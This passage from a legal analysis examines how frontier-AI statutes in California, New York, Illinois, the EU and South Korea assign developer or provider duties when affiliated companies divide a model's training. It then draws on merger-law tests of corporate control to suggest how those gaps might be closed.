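The transparency report, however, is due when a frontier developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. Alpha's handover to Beta doesn't count as deployment, because the definition excludes giving someone a model mainly for further development. Beta does deploy the model, but on the literal reading it is not a developer. Nobody would have to publish a report when Beta releases the model, unless the state could show that Beta was acting on Alpha's behalf.

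Treating Parent as the only developer could leave some of Alpha's employees with less whistleblower protection. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report certain dangers. If those employees work for Alpha and Alpha dismisses them, a prohibition that applies to Parent may not help them. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, but they would lose the specific protection SB 53 was meant to add.

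Such a dismissal is also one of the more likely ways for the definition to reach a court. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, but an employee can sue over retaliation. To win under SB 53, the employee would have to prove that the employer was a frontier developer.

### New York and Illinois treat a group as a person

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It repeats California's definition of a frontier developer almost word for word, including the test of how much computing power the person has used. Unlike California's SB 53, it also defines "person". The definition covers individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations, several other forms, and any "group of persons acting in concert".

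That phrase changes the result in the running case. If Parent, Alpha and Beta are following one plan, together they are one person, and that person trained the model using 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A regulator would still have to prove the plan, and how much coordination the phrase requires is uncertain. Common ownership is not essential, so two unrelated companies could also form a group.

Suppose two unaffiliated companies, each with $300 million in revenue, train a model in concert. Neither would meet the revenue test for a large frontier developer alone, but as one person they would have $600 million in revenue and would probably qualify.

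A group has no bank account or registered address, and New York's act does not specify which member must publish the framework or pay the penalty. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the members have a reason to dispute which of them is responsible. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules to implement it. Those rules could require each group to nominate a responsible company.

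The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, has nearly the same definition of a person, including people acting in concert. But it defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts its training, "using computing power" above the threshold. It omits California's wording about what the person has used or intends to use.

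Their absence makes it easier to cover Beta without relying on the group. Beta trains a frontier model, and the computing power that went into the model meets the threshold. A company could still argue that "using computing power" refers to the person's own training rather than the model's total, but it would have less textual support than in California.

The Illinois law is less clear about timing. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Illinois defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A company three weeks into a long run could argue that no such model exists yet, although that reading would give the law's words about initiating training little purpose.

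Other California law offers only limited help. The Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rules, has a general definition of "person" that includes associations, organisations, partnerships and corporations, but does not mention joint ventures or acting in concert. The state's unfair-competition law, in the same Business and Professions Code as the developer's main duties, has a definition that ends with "other organizations of persons", but it applies only to its own chapter. The state could argue that Alpha and Beta form an association, but that would be easier if they had some shared management or an agreement with each other.

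The drafters of SB 53 could have used the missing phrase. California's Political Reform Act, a campaign-finance law, has nearly the same definition of a person as the New York and Illinois acts. So did SB 1047, the AI bill that preceded SB 53 and had the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The companies can therefore argue that the legislature knew how to cover a group and chose not to in SB 53. The state can answer that SB 53 was a new and shorter bill, so the omission may mean very little.

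The difference between the states will probably matter less from 2027. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which should include any model on sale nationwide. A group that has to publish documents for New York can publish them for California with little extra work, although California's Attorney General can enforce only California's definition.

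### Earlier drafts and the sale of a model

SB 1047 defined a developer as the person who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned one above the limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. A covered model was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

These rules would not have covered Alpha or Beta separately. Alpha's initial training fell short of the threshold, so its base model was not a covered model, and Beta's reinforcement learning did not count as fine-tuning one. To cover them, the state would have had to treat them as a group acting in concert. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

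The first version of New York's RAISE Act also used costs in its definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a frontier model was either a model that required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a student model distilled from a frontier model, with a cost threshold of $5 million. The duties applied to a "large developer", which the New York State Legislature defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of over $100 million on computing for such models.

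At Heim's rental price and 40 per cent utilisation, Alpha's stage would cost about $113 million and Beta's about $63 million. Alpha would pass the spending test, but its own model is below 10^26 operations and so would not be a frontier model. Beta would have produced a frontier model but spent too little to pass the test. The first text therefore had much the same weakness as SB 53, though the weakness came from counting dollars rather than operations.

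DLA Piper (2025) reported in December that a deal between Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators was expected to replace the cost figures in New York's act. The amended act now uses California's $500 million revenue test. This change brought affiliates into New York's law, because the old test counted only the person's own spending. It also removed the $5 million rule for distillation, so none of the three states now has a special rule for student models.

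The first text, the New York State Legislature's earlier print, also included a rule for sales in its definition of a large developer. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer. The rule was simple to apply when an independent company bought a model outright. It was easier to misuse within a corporate group, because Parent could have moved a model and its accompanying duties to a subsidiary with no money or safety staff.

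The amended act has no such rule. A large frontier developer must update its ownership filing when there is a sale, but whether a company is a developer depends on what it trained. After an outright sale, the seller is still a person who "has trained" the model, and the buyer, which now has the weights, is not a developer unless it trains the model further. If the model then causes harm, it is unclear who must report the incident, because a developer has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models and the seller no longer owns this one.

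The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, would have made the buyer of all rights in a model its frontier developer. Didech later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, which has no such rule.

SB 315 briefly had a rule about companies that modify someone else's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on May 19, provided that the original trainer was not the developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The company that made the new version would be a developer if it met the definition itself. Another amendment from Edly-Allen deleted the rule two days later. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate adopted both amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day, 52 to 5.

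The deleted rule was badly drafted because, read literally, it could have released the original trainer from its duties for its own model as soon as an unaffiliated company modified a copy. But it would have helped with corporate groups. Since it applied only to modifications by unaffiliated companies, it implied that Alpha would stay responsible if its sister company Beta modified the model. The second amendment contains no reason for the deletion, so a court should be slow to infer that the legislature rejected continued responsibility in that case.

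### What ownership filings and audits reveal

Section 1428 of New York's act prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include the developer's identity, every name under which it does business and the addresses of its offices in the state. The developer must renew it every two years, and sooner if the model's ownership changes or other information in the statement changes materially.

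The ownership rules depend on whether the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it, along with former holders from the preceding five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those with at least 50 per cent. In the running case, Beta would have to name Parent either way. It would not have to name Alpha, because the rule covers a developer's owners, not its sister companies. A regulator could connect Alpha and Beta if both filed and named Parent.

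They may not both file, because the duty applies only to large frontier developers, and companies that rely on the literal reading will conclude that they have nothing to disclose. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a group that earns $3 billion. The filings will be most useful for studying groups that already accept that they are covered.

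Ownership filings under New York's act could also miss influence that does not come from shares. Before SpaceX bought Cursor, it had an option to buy the company and supplied the computer on which Cursor trained. A filing would not have had to mention the computing contract, and it is unclear whether it would have had to mention the option, because the act doesn't define beneficial ownership.

Illinois has almost the same filing rule, with yearly renewal. Like New York, it must publish a list of the developers that have filed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the disclosure requirement begins on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

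The audits could reveal more than the filings. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in it and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for implementing them. To assess this properly in the running case, Beta's auditor would probably need to learn who at Alpha trained the base model and who at Parent could stop the work.

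Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. But the auditor's task is to check compliance with the safety framework and the related publication duties, not to decide whether the right company hired the auditor or whether another company's computing belongs in the total. An auditor may come across evidence of a divided run, but the act doesn't require a search for one.

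### The name on the document

SB 53 does not require a transparency report to give the developer's legal name. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, and the model's languages, forms of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer can therefore comply by using a brand name, even if readers can't tell from it which company owes the duties. For example, Google adopted the name "Google DeepMind" in 2023 when it combined DeepMind, a London company it owned, with Google Brain, a research team inside Google. Readers cannot tell from that name alone which legal entity trained a particular model.

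New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements should help here, because they link a developer's identity to its business names. Even a correct legal name shows only who the company considers responsible. If Parent publishes a framework naming itself as the developer, it will have difficulty denying this later. The state can still argue that Parent directed the training if the framework names only Beta. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it does not expressly prohibit naming the wrong affiliate.

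A careful corporate group would state in its framework which legal person accepts the duties, which affiliates work on the model and whether the framework binds all of them. This would also help on release day, because one company would already have accepted responsibility for the transparency report, whichever subsidiary put the model on sale.

### Who can settle the question

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to issue a binding definition of a developer. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that recognise equivalent federal incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature. A binding definition would have to come from the courts or an amendment. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified definitions has the same wording as the original act.

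New York can act faster because its new office can make rules without waiting for a lawsuit. Illinois's emergency management agency must recommend any updates to the act in a yearly report, but the first report is not due until January 1, 2029. Didech's separate bill would have let the Illinois Attorney General update the definition of a frontier developer by rule.

Congress could replace all of these definitions. *The FRONTIER Act*, the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, uses the term "very large frontier developer" and provides for licensed outside reviewers to assess those developers' safety frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts with the same figures as the state laws, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law that left SB 53 in force could still affect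 it, because California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes.

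## Naming the responsible company under the EU and South Korean laws

Under California's SB 53, whether a company is a developer depends partly on its own computing. The EU AI Act applies its compute threshold only to the model and places the duties on the company that releases it. Dividing a training run among affiliates therefore does little to lower the total compute that counts in Europe, but it can make it unclear which affiliate owes the duties.

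### The provider is the company that releases the model

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page with the official text of the act's definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company can do this through a download, an app or an API (a connection that lets other firms' software use the model), whether or not it charges for access.

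A provider therefore needs some connection to the model's development and has to release the model. Paying someone else to do all the work is enough of a connection, and the definition sets no minimum share of the computing. In the running case, Beta did 36 per cent of the computing and released the finished model under its own name. If the two stages were one project, Beta is the provider of a model trained with 14 times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Under a literal reading of California's law, nobody is responsible on the same facts.

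A company that commissions a model from a contractor keeps the duty itself. In one example in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, company A has company B develop a model on its behalf, and A places it on the market. A is the provider, even if B's engineers designed the training run and all the computing ran on B's chips. The owner of a rented data centre fits the definition of a provider even less, because it neither develops the model nor releases it.

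This approach comes from European product safety law, which treats a company that sells a toaster under its own brand as the manufacturer even if another firm made it. Regulators and customers can find the company whose name is on the product, and that company can delay the release if tests go badly. But it may know very little about the training, so a company that commissions a model needs a contractual right to the contractor's records to meet its documentation duties.

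A provider that places a model on the EU market has the same duties wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU, such as in California or Singapore, must also appoint a representative in the EU before the release.

### Uploads, first supplies and exports

Under the guidelines, if company A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that company C runs, A is the provider, even though C's servers deliver the file to users. When a consortium releases a model, its coordinator is usually the provider.

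A company can also become a provider without dealing with the public. The Commission considers that an upstream firm places its model on the market when it first makes the model available to a downstream firm in the EU. The downstream firm may then build the model into a product, such as a medical chatbot, and become the provider of what the act calls an AI system, with the duties that apply to such systems. The upstream firm keeps the duties for the model.

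If the upstream firm first supplies the model outside the EU and the downstream firm later sells its product in the EU, the upstream firm is normally still the model's provider. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU. If the downstream firm then sells the product there anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

An upstream firm can sue an unrelated customer that ignores such an exclusion, but sister companies are unlikely to sue each other. Alpha could forbid European use in its licence to Beta, do nothing when Beta launched a product in Europe, and argue that only Beta owed duties for the model. The Commission could reply that an exclusion isn't clear and unequivocal if Parent had planned the European launch from the start. The project approvals and budgets should show whether it had.

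Whether Alpha's handover of a checkpoint to Beta counts as a first supply is less certain. It might, because the two are separate legal persons and Alpha may charge Beta for the licence. But the Commission's example concerns a firm that builds a model into a product, not one that continues training it. The guidelines also refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which describes making a product available as a transfer after manufacture. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

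An unfinished checkpoint that only Beta receives is therefore probably not on the market. If Alpha also licenses the base model to outside customers in the EU, that model is on the market and Alpha is its provider.

### The one-third rule

Once Alpha has released its base model, Beta may become a provider too by modifying it. The AI Act does not specify how large a modification has to be, so the Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. A downstream company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

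The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. A fixed number of operations would cover routine work on large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission also considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the model's risks. Few modifications were that large when it published the guidelines, and it described the test as mainly forward-looking. In its FAQ, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Reinforcement learning on the scale Cursor reported may make those circumstances more common.

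If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 otherwise. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that threshold. For a base model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the usual limit is 3 × 10^25, while the replacement limit is about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-ninth of that. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers. Beta could hardly claim that it could not learn its sister company's figure.

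A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

The one-third rule applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Work by or for the original provider stays part of the same model, however large it is. The Commission may distinguish the two cases by who controls the weights. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model through a laboratory's API, the customer sends in training examples but the weights stay on the laboratory's machines, so the laboratory may count as the one making the modification.

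### The running case at two sizes

Beta's reinforcement learning used 56 per cent as much computing as training Alpha's base model (0.5 / 0.9), well over a third. That percentage matters only if Alpha had already released the base model and Beta modified it independently. Alpha would then be the provider of the base model, and Beta the provider of the finished one. If Beta did the work for Alpha, there would be one model with a total of 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and Alpha would remain its provider.

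At this size, every version of the model is far above the European threshold, so the only uncertainty is which company owes the duties. At a tenth of the size, Alpha uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations and Beta uses 0.5 × 10^25. The base model is just below the threshold and the finished model is above it, so the relationship between the companies can also determine whether anyone has systemic-risk duties.

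| Facts | Provider | Systemic-risk duties at full size | Systemic-risk duties at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project; only Beta releases a model | Beta | Beta | Beta |
| Alpha releases the base model; Beta improves it for Alpha | Alpha | Alpha | Alpha |
| Alpha releases the base model; Beta modifies it independently | Alpha for the base model, Beta for the finished one | both | Beta only |
| As above, but Beta uses 0.2 instead of 0.5 | Alpha, for the base model only | Alpha | nobody |

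In the third row, Beta used only half the threshold amount itself, but it has systemic-risk duties at the smaller size because its model's total includes Alpha's computing. Beta must notify the Commission of the full 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

The last row shows a gap in the guidelines. Beta's modification uses 0.2 / 0.9, or 22 per cent, of the original computing, so Beta does not become a provider. Alpha is the provider of a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but no company is its provider.

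The gap is narrow if only one company modifies the model. It exists when the base model took between 0.75 and 1.0 × 10^25 operations to train, and the total for the finished model can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. A series of independent companies could exceed that total if each compared the computation it added with the amount used to train the version it received. The guidelines don't specify whether "original model" means the latest version or the first.

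The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still find that a modification below it changed the model significantly. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. In either case, it would first have to learn that the finished model existed and how the companies had made it.

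Companies may sometimes prefer to count as one project because it can give them more time to comply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. If Alpha released the base model in June 2025 and Beta later improved it on Alpha's behalf, it is still the same model and should get the later deadline. If Beta instead modified it independently and passed the one-third threshold, Beta would have a new model that doesn't qualify for the extra time.

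### Sister companies

The guidelines contain no rule for companies in the same group. Alpha and Beta are separate legal persons, so they are distinct in the ordinary sense. Common ownership doesn't prove that Beta acts for Alpha, because a group may own two laboratories that license each other's models on the same terms they offer to outsiders. Signs of a single project would be much better evidence that Beta acts for Alpha, especially an early plan that assigned the second stage to Beta.

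The phrase "on behalf of the provider" is hard to apply when a parent company gives the orders. If Parent tells Alpha to pretrain a model and tells Beta to finish it, Beta is arguably working for Parent and not for Alpha. Read literally, the phrase could make Beta an independent modifier, even though its managers made no decisions of their own. The better view is probably that the two stages produce one model, because the Commission also states in the guidelines that different stages of a model's development are not different models.

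That makes the total 1.4, but it does not make the three companies one provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added and changed several definitions but did not change that of "provider". However, according to recital 31, part of the regulation's statement of reasons, the AI Office should have sole authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same provider developed both the system and the model, or when the two developers are providers "that form part of the same undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies under one parent's decisive influence.

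The recital suggests that a single undertaking can contain several providers, since the legislature would not have needed to add the second case if a whole corporate group were one provider. Parent's lawyers could use this to argue that the duties belong to one named company. The Commission could respond that the definition of a provider also covers an "other body", and that it has accepted that a consortium might be a provider. That response is weaker for a corporate group, which doesn't usually release anything as a group.

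Brands are a more practical problem. Beta might run the API and sign the customer contracts while the model carries a trademark that Parent owns. Beta would then have placed the model on the market, but not clearly under its "own" trademark. Parent may have ordered the model but would not have released it. The customer terms and the notification to the Commission should name the same company, since each company could use a mismatch to argue that the other is responsible.

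### Models that stay inside the group

In the Commission's view, a model that a group uses only internally still counts as placed on the market if the processes it supports are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect people's rights in the EU. If Beta never offered the finished model to customers but used it to decide insurance claims from French customers, the model would be on the market.

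A model that only helps Alpha's researchers run experiments would probably not count as placed on the market. A teacher model is a harder case. Suppose Alpha trains a teacher, keeps it private and uses its answers to train a student that Beta sells. The student would not exist without the teacher, but customers could still use the student if Alpha deleted the teacher. The Commission's list has no example of this kind.

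If Alpha trains an internal model and Beta uses it on French insurance claims, the first-supply example suggests that Alpha is the provider, because Alpha made the model available to another legal person. But Beta could be the provider if it ordered the model for its own use. The guidelines do not specify which company is the provider in this case, so a careful group would decide before Beta starts using the model.

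California's law covers more of these models, since a company can become a frontier developer by starting to train a model, whether or not it ever releases it. In the EU, the duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training ends, but it applies to a "provider", and the definition of a provider requires a release. These two EU rules are consistent for a company that intends to release its model. They leave it unclear whether a group that plans to keep a very large model in-house must notify the Commission.

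### Whose turnover limits the fine

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a copy of the official text, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of "their annual total worldwide turnover" (revenue from sales) in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent of Beta's $20 million turnover is $600,000, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. Three per cent of the group's $3 billion turnover is $90 million.

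In Article 101, the word "their" refers to providers, which favours counting only the turnover of the company that owes the duties. Article 99, which sets fines for other breaches, instead refers to the turnover of an "undertaking". The company could therefore argue that the legislature knew how to include the group's revenue and did not do so in Article 101.

The Commission can argue from data protection law. In *ILVA* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the maximum fine under the General Data Protection Regulation depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, including the parent. The purpose of that rule applies equally well here, since a fine large enough to hurt Beta may be less than 1 per cent of what its group earns in a year. But the regulation's rule on fines uses the word "undertaking" and Article 101 doesn't, so the case doesn't settle what Article 101 means.

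The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out how the Commission will conduct cases against providers, but does not explain how to calculate turnover. It refers to fining "a specific provider" for that provider's own conduct, which suggests that each decision will name one company. However, a decision can name Beta and still use the group's turnover to set the maximum fine, so the wording does not settle whose turnover counts. The regulation also requires the Commission to check whether outside experts share ownership, management or staff with a provider before treating them as independent of it, but contains no similar test for whether two developers are really separate.

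Naming Parent as the provider would not fully solve the problem. A holding company may have almost no sales of its own, so the maximum fine would still depend on whether its turnover includes its subsidiaries' turnover. Until a court decides, a group should assume the higher maximum is possible.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. This should give it time to pursue the right affiliate if it starts with the wrong one. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market and, in urgent cases, block a model before finishing its investigation. For a large group, losing a product in Europe could easily cost more than a €15 million fine, whichever subsidiary the decision names.

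### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing. The law places duties on an "AI business operator", defined as any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Alpha and Beta would both fit this definition, and Parent might too. The safety duties apply to systems at or above a cumulative 10^26 operations, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Operators of these systems may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and report on both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law also covers systems outside South Korea that affect users or markets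 there.

The finished model in the running case should meet the threshold however the two subsidiaries divided the work, because the threshold applies to the system's cumulative total. It is harder to tell which subsidiary must file the plan. IAPP notes that the act gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain each duty applies to, and that the decree and the ministry's non-binding guidelines clarify much of this. The definition covers single entities and does not combine sister companies into one operator. A mistake would cost little at first. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists fines of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to give a required notice, failing to appoint a local representative or disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. On that list, a missing safety plan leads to a fine only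 if a company disobeys an order to correct it, and the order has to name the company.

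## Testing for control with merger law

California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a frontier developer's own but doesn't define the control that makes companies affiliates. The New York and Illinois acts also appear to leave control undefined. This makes no difference to Parent, Alpha and Beta, but it matters a great deal for a laboratory whose cloud supplier owns part of it and can veto its budget.

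Merger authorities have long had to decide when one company controls another, because a merger is essentially a change of control. Their tests differ enough that the same investor can control a laboratory under one country's law but not another's.

### The formula in securities law

SB 53's definition of an affiliate closely follows one in American securities law. Securities Law Blog, a law firm's site, quotes Rule 405 under the Securities Act of 1933, which covers anyone who "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries" controls a company, is controlled by it or shares its controller. Unlike SB 53, Rule 405 also defines control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines it as the power to "direct or cause the direction of" a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or something else.

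A court could reasonably apply this definition to SB 53, because courts often assume that legislators who copy a legal formula also mean to copy its established meaning. California's Corporations Code supports this reading, because it combines a very similar definition of an affiliate with a very similar definition of control. But for a few purposes, including shareholder votes on some mergers, the code requires more than half of the votes for control. A laboratory could cite this exception as evidence that control has no single meaning in California law.

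Rule 405 sets no percentage threshold, so lawyers have to weigh all the facts. In a letter that Securities Law Blog quotes, Securities and Exchange Commission staff treated being an officer, a director or a 10 per cent shareholder as one fact among others. According to Mondaq's *Affiliate Status Under SEC and Nasdaq Rules*, someone who holds 10 per cent of the votes is typically assumed in practice to be an affiliate, but can try to rebut that assumption.

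That habit suits securities law, where the definition mainly limits how insiders can sell shares to the public. If an investor's lawyers wrongly treat it as an affiliate, it may have to sell its shares more slowly. Under SB 53, the same mistake would subject a small laboratory to the duties and penalties meant for large frontier developers. A court that borrowed the definition should therefore be wary of also borrowing the 10 per cent assumption.

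### Half the votes, profits or directors

The American test for merger notification is much more predictable. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify the federal government of large acquisitions before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, is one of the two agencies that receive these notices. Under its rules, an investor controls an entity if it meets any one of these conditions:

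- it holds at least 50 per cent of a company's voting shares
- it has a right to at least 50 per cent of the profits of an unincorporated entity, or of the assets if the entity dissolves
- it has a contractual power to name at least 50 per cent of a corporation's directors.

The version of the rule in *Hart-Scott-Rodino Regulations* extends the condition about directors to non-profit corporations. This is useful because a non-profit has managed one of the leading AI laboratories.

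Only present rights count, so non-voting shares and unexercised options don't give an investor control of a corporation, even if it could later convert them into a majority. Under this test, SpaceX's option to buy Cursor and its supply of computing would not have given it control on their own before the purchase closed.

An investor entitled to 60 per cent of the profits of a limited liability company (LLC) could control it without having any votes, because an LLC is unincorporated. OpenAI's for-profit business was an LLC when Microsoft was investing most heavily in it, but FTC staff wrote in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that they knew of no public disclosure describing the nature of Microsoft's ownership. Outsiders who can't see the contract can make little use of the test, however precise it is.

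After establishing who controls whom, lawyers follow the chain up to an entity that nobody else controls, called the ultimate parent entity. According to *HSR Control Tests/Ultimate Parent Entity*, a practice manual, the "person" making an acquisition is the ultimate parent and every entity it controls. Where the size of that person matters, the sales and assets of the whole group count. If two parents each own half of a company, both are its ultimate parents, which matters for joint ventures.

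Control passes down a chain of ownership without being diluted. Suppose Parent owned 60 per cent of a holding company that owned 50 per cent of Beta. Parent's economic share of Beta would be 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5). But Parent would control the holding company and the holding company would control Beta, so all of Beta's sales would count towards Parent's group.

A state could define a person the same way for training compute. Parent, Alpha and Beta would then be one person that had used 1.4 × 10^26 operations on the model. The regulator wouldn't have to prove a common plan or decide which company "used" the chips. Such a rule could build on SB 53's definition of affiliates.

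Any 50 per cent rule misses an investor that stops at 49 per cent. The HSR rules partly deal with this by requiring the agencies to disregard devices that companies adopt to avoid notification. That doesn't help when an investor chose 49 per cent for tax or accounting reasons and has as much influence as a 50 per cent holder would.

### Decisive influence in the European Union

The EU Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company through shares, contracts or any other means. It sets no minimum shareholding. An investor with 35 per cent of the votes can have decisive influence if so few other shareholders attend meetings that the investor usually wins the vote.

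An investor that cannot win a vote can also have decisive influence if it can veto strategic decisions. The European Commission's guidance calls this negative control. The investor cannot impose its own plan, but the company needs its agreement to adopt any other. The vetoes that usually matter cover the budget, the business plan and the appointment of senior managers. Vetoes over new share issues, changes to the company's constitution or its liquidation are normally not enough, because they only protect the value of a minority stake.

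Supply contracts can also contribute to control. Under the same guidance, a very important long-term supply agreement can give the supplier decisive influence over the customer if the customer depends economically on the supplier and the two also have structural links, such as shares. A laboratory that rents nearly all its chips from one of its largest shareholders could fit that description.

The regulation has a narrower rule for adding up turnover. Article 5(4) combines a company's turnover with that of its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries. To count, a parent generally needs more than half of the capital, business assets or votes, the power to appoint more than half of the board, or a right to manage the company's affairs. An investor whose only power is a set of vetoes could therefore count as controlling a laboratory when the Commission decides whether to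 review the investment, but Article 5(4) probably wouldn't add the investor's turnover to the laboratory's.

This distinction is a useful precedent for SB 53, whose affiliate rule also exists to add up revenue. A veto may be a good reason for a regulator to examine an investment, but the regulator may need a stronger tie before adding the two companies' sales together.

Article 5 also covers deals that companies carry out in stages. If the same parties transfer parts of a business in two or more transactions within two years, the Commission treats them as a single transaction on the date of the last one. Otherwise, a seller could hand over a business in five pieces, each too small for review.

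An AI law could borrow this idea for training jobs. If one laboratory paid another for four separate jobs of 0.3 × 10^26 operations within two years, the regulator could start by adding them together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Rules that add up the stages of a single model already cover part of this problem. A two-year rule would help mainly when the companies claim that the jobs belonged to different models and their records don't show whether that is true. It could also wrongly combine separate models, so the companies would need a chance to prove that the models were separate.

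### The single economic unit

EU competition law also uses decisive influence to decide which companies form a single economic unit, or undertaking, and so which are liable for a cartel. Merger review requires only that a parent could exercise decisive influence, while in a cartel case the Commission normally has to show that the parent actually exercised it.

Complete ownership makes this much easier to prove. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may presume that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares actually exercises decisive influence over it. The parent can try to rebut the presumption. In *Sumal* (2021), the Court held that a subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a concrete link to the infringement.

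If an AI law adopted this approach, a regulator could presume that Parent directed Alpha and Beta, and Parent would have to produce evidence that it did not. In *Bestfoods*, the American case about a polluting chemical plant, the government instead had to show that the parent directed the relevant operations. The European presumption is especially helpful when the group holds most of the evidence. But it would apply only to a wholly or almost wholly owned subsidiary, so it would not settle the position of a large minority investor.

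### Material influence in Britain

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can act at a lower level of influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision on that partnership, describes three levels of control:

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals |
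| De facto control | determine the company's policy without a majority of votes |
| Controlling interest | outvote everyone else |

Policy here means the company's strategic direction and its behaviour in the market. A veto usually suggests only material influence, because de facto control requires the power to decide what the company does. An investor with negative control under EU merger law may therefore have only the lowest level of control under UK law, but that is enough for the CMA to review its investment.

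A shareholder with more than 25 per cent of the votes in a British company can block special resolutions, which companies need for major changes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several ways an investor with fewer votes can also have material influence. The investor may be able to block resolutions in practice because other shareholders rarely vote. They may defer to its industry expertise, or it may be able to threaten to withdraw a loan. When the company is an AI laboratory, the CMA also considers whether a computing or distribution agreement makes it dependent on the supplier.

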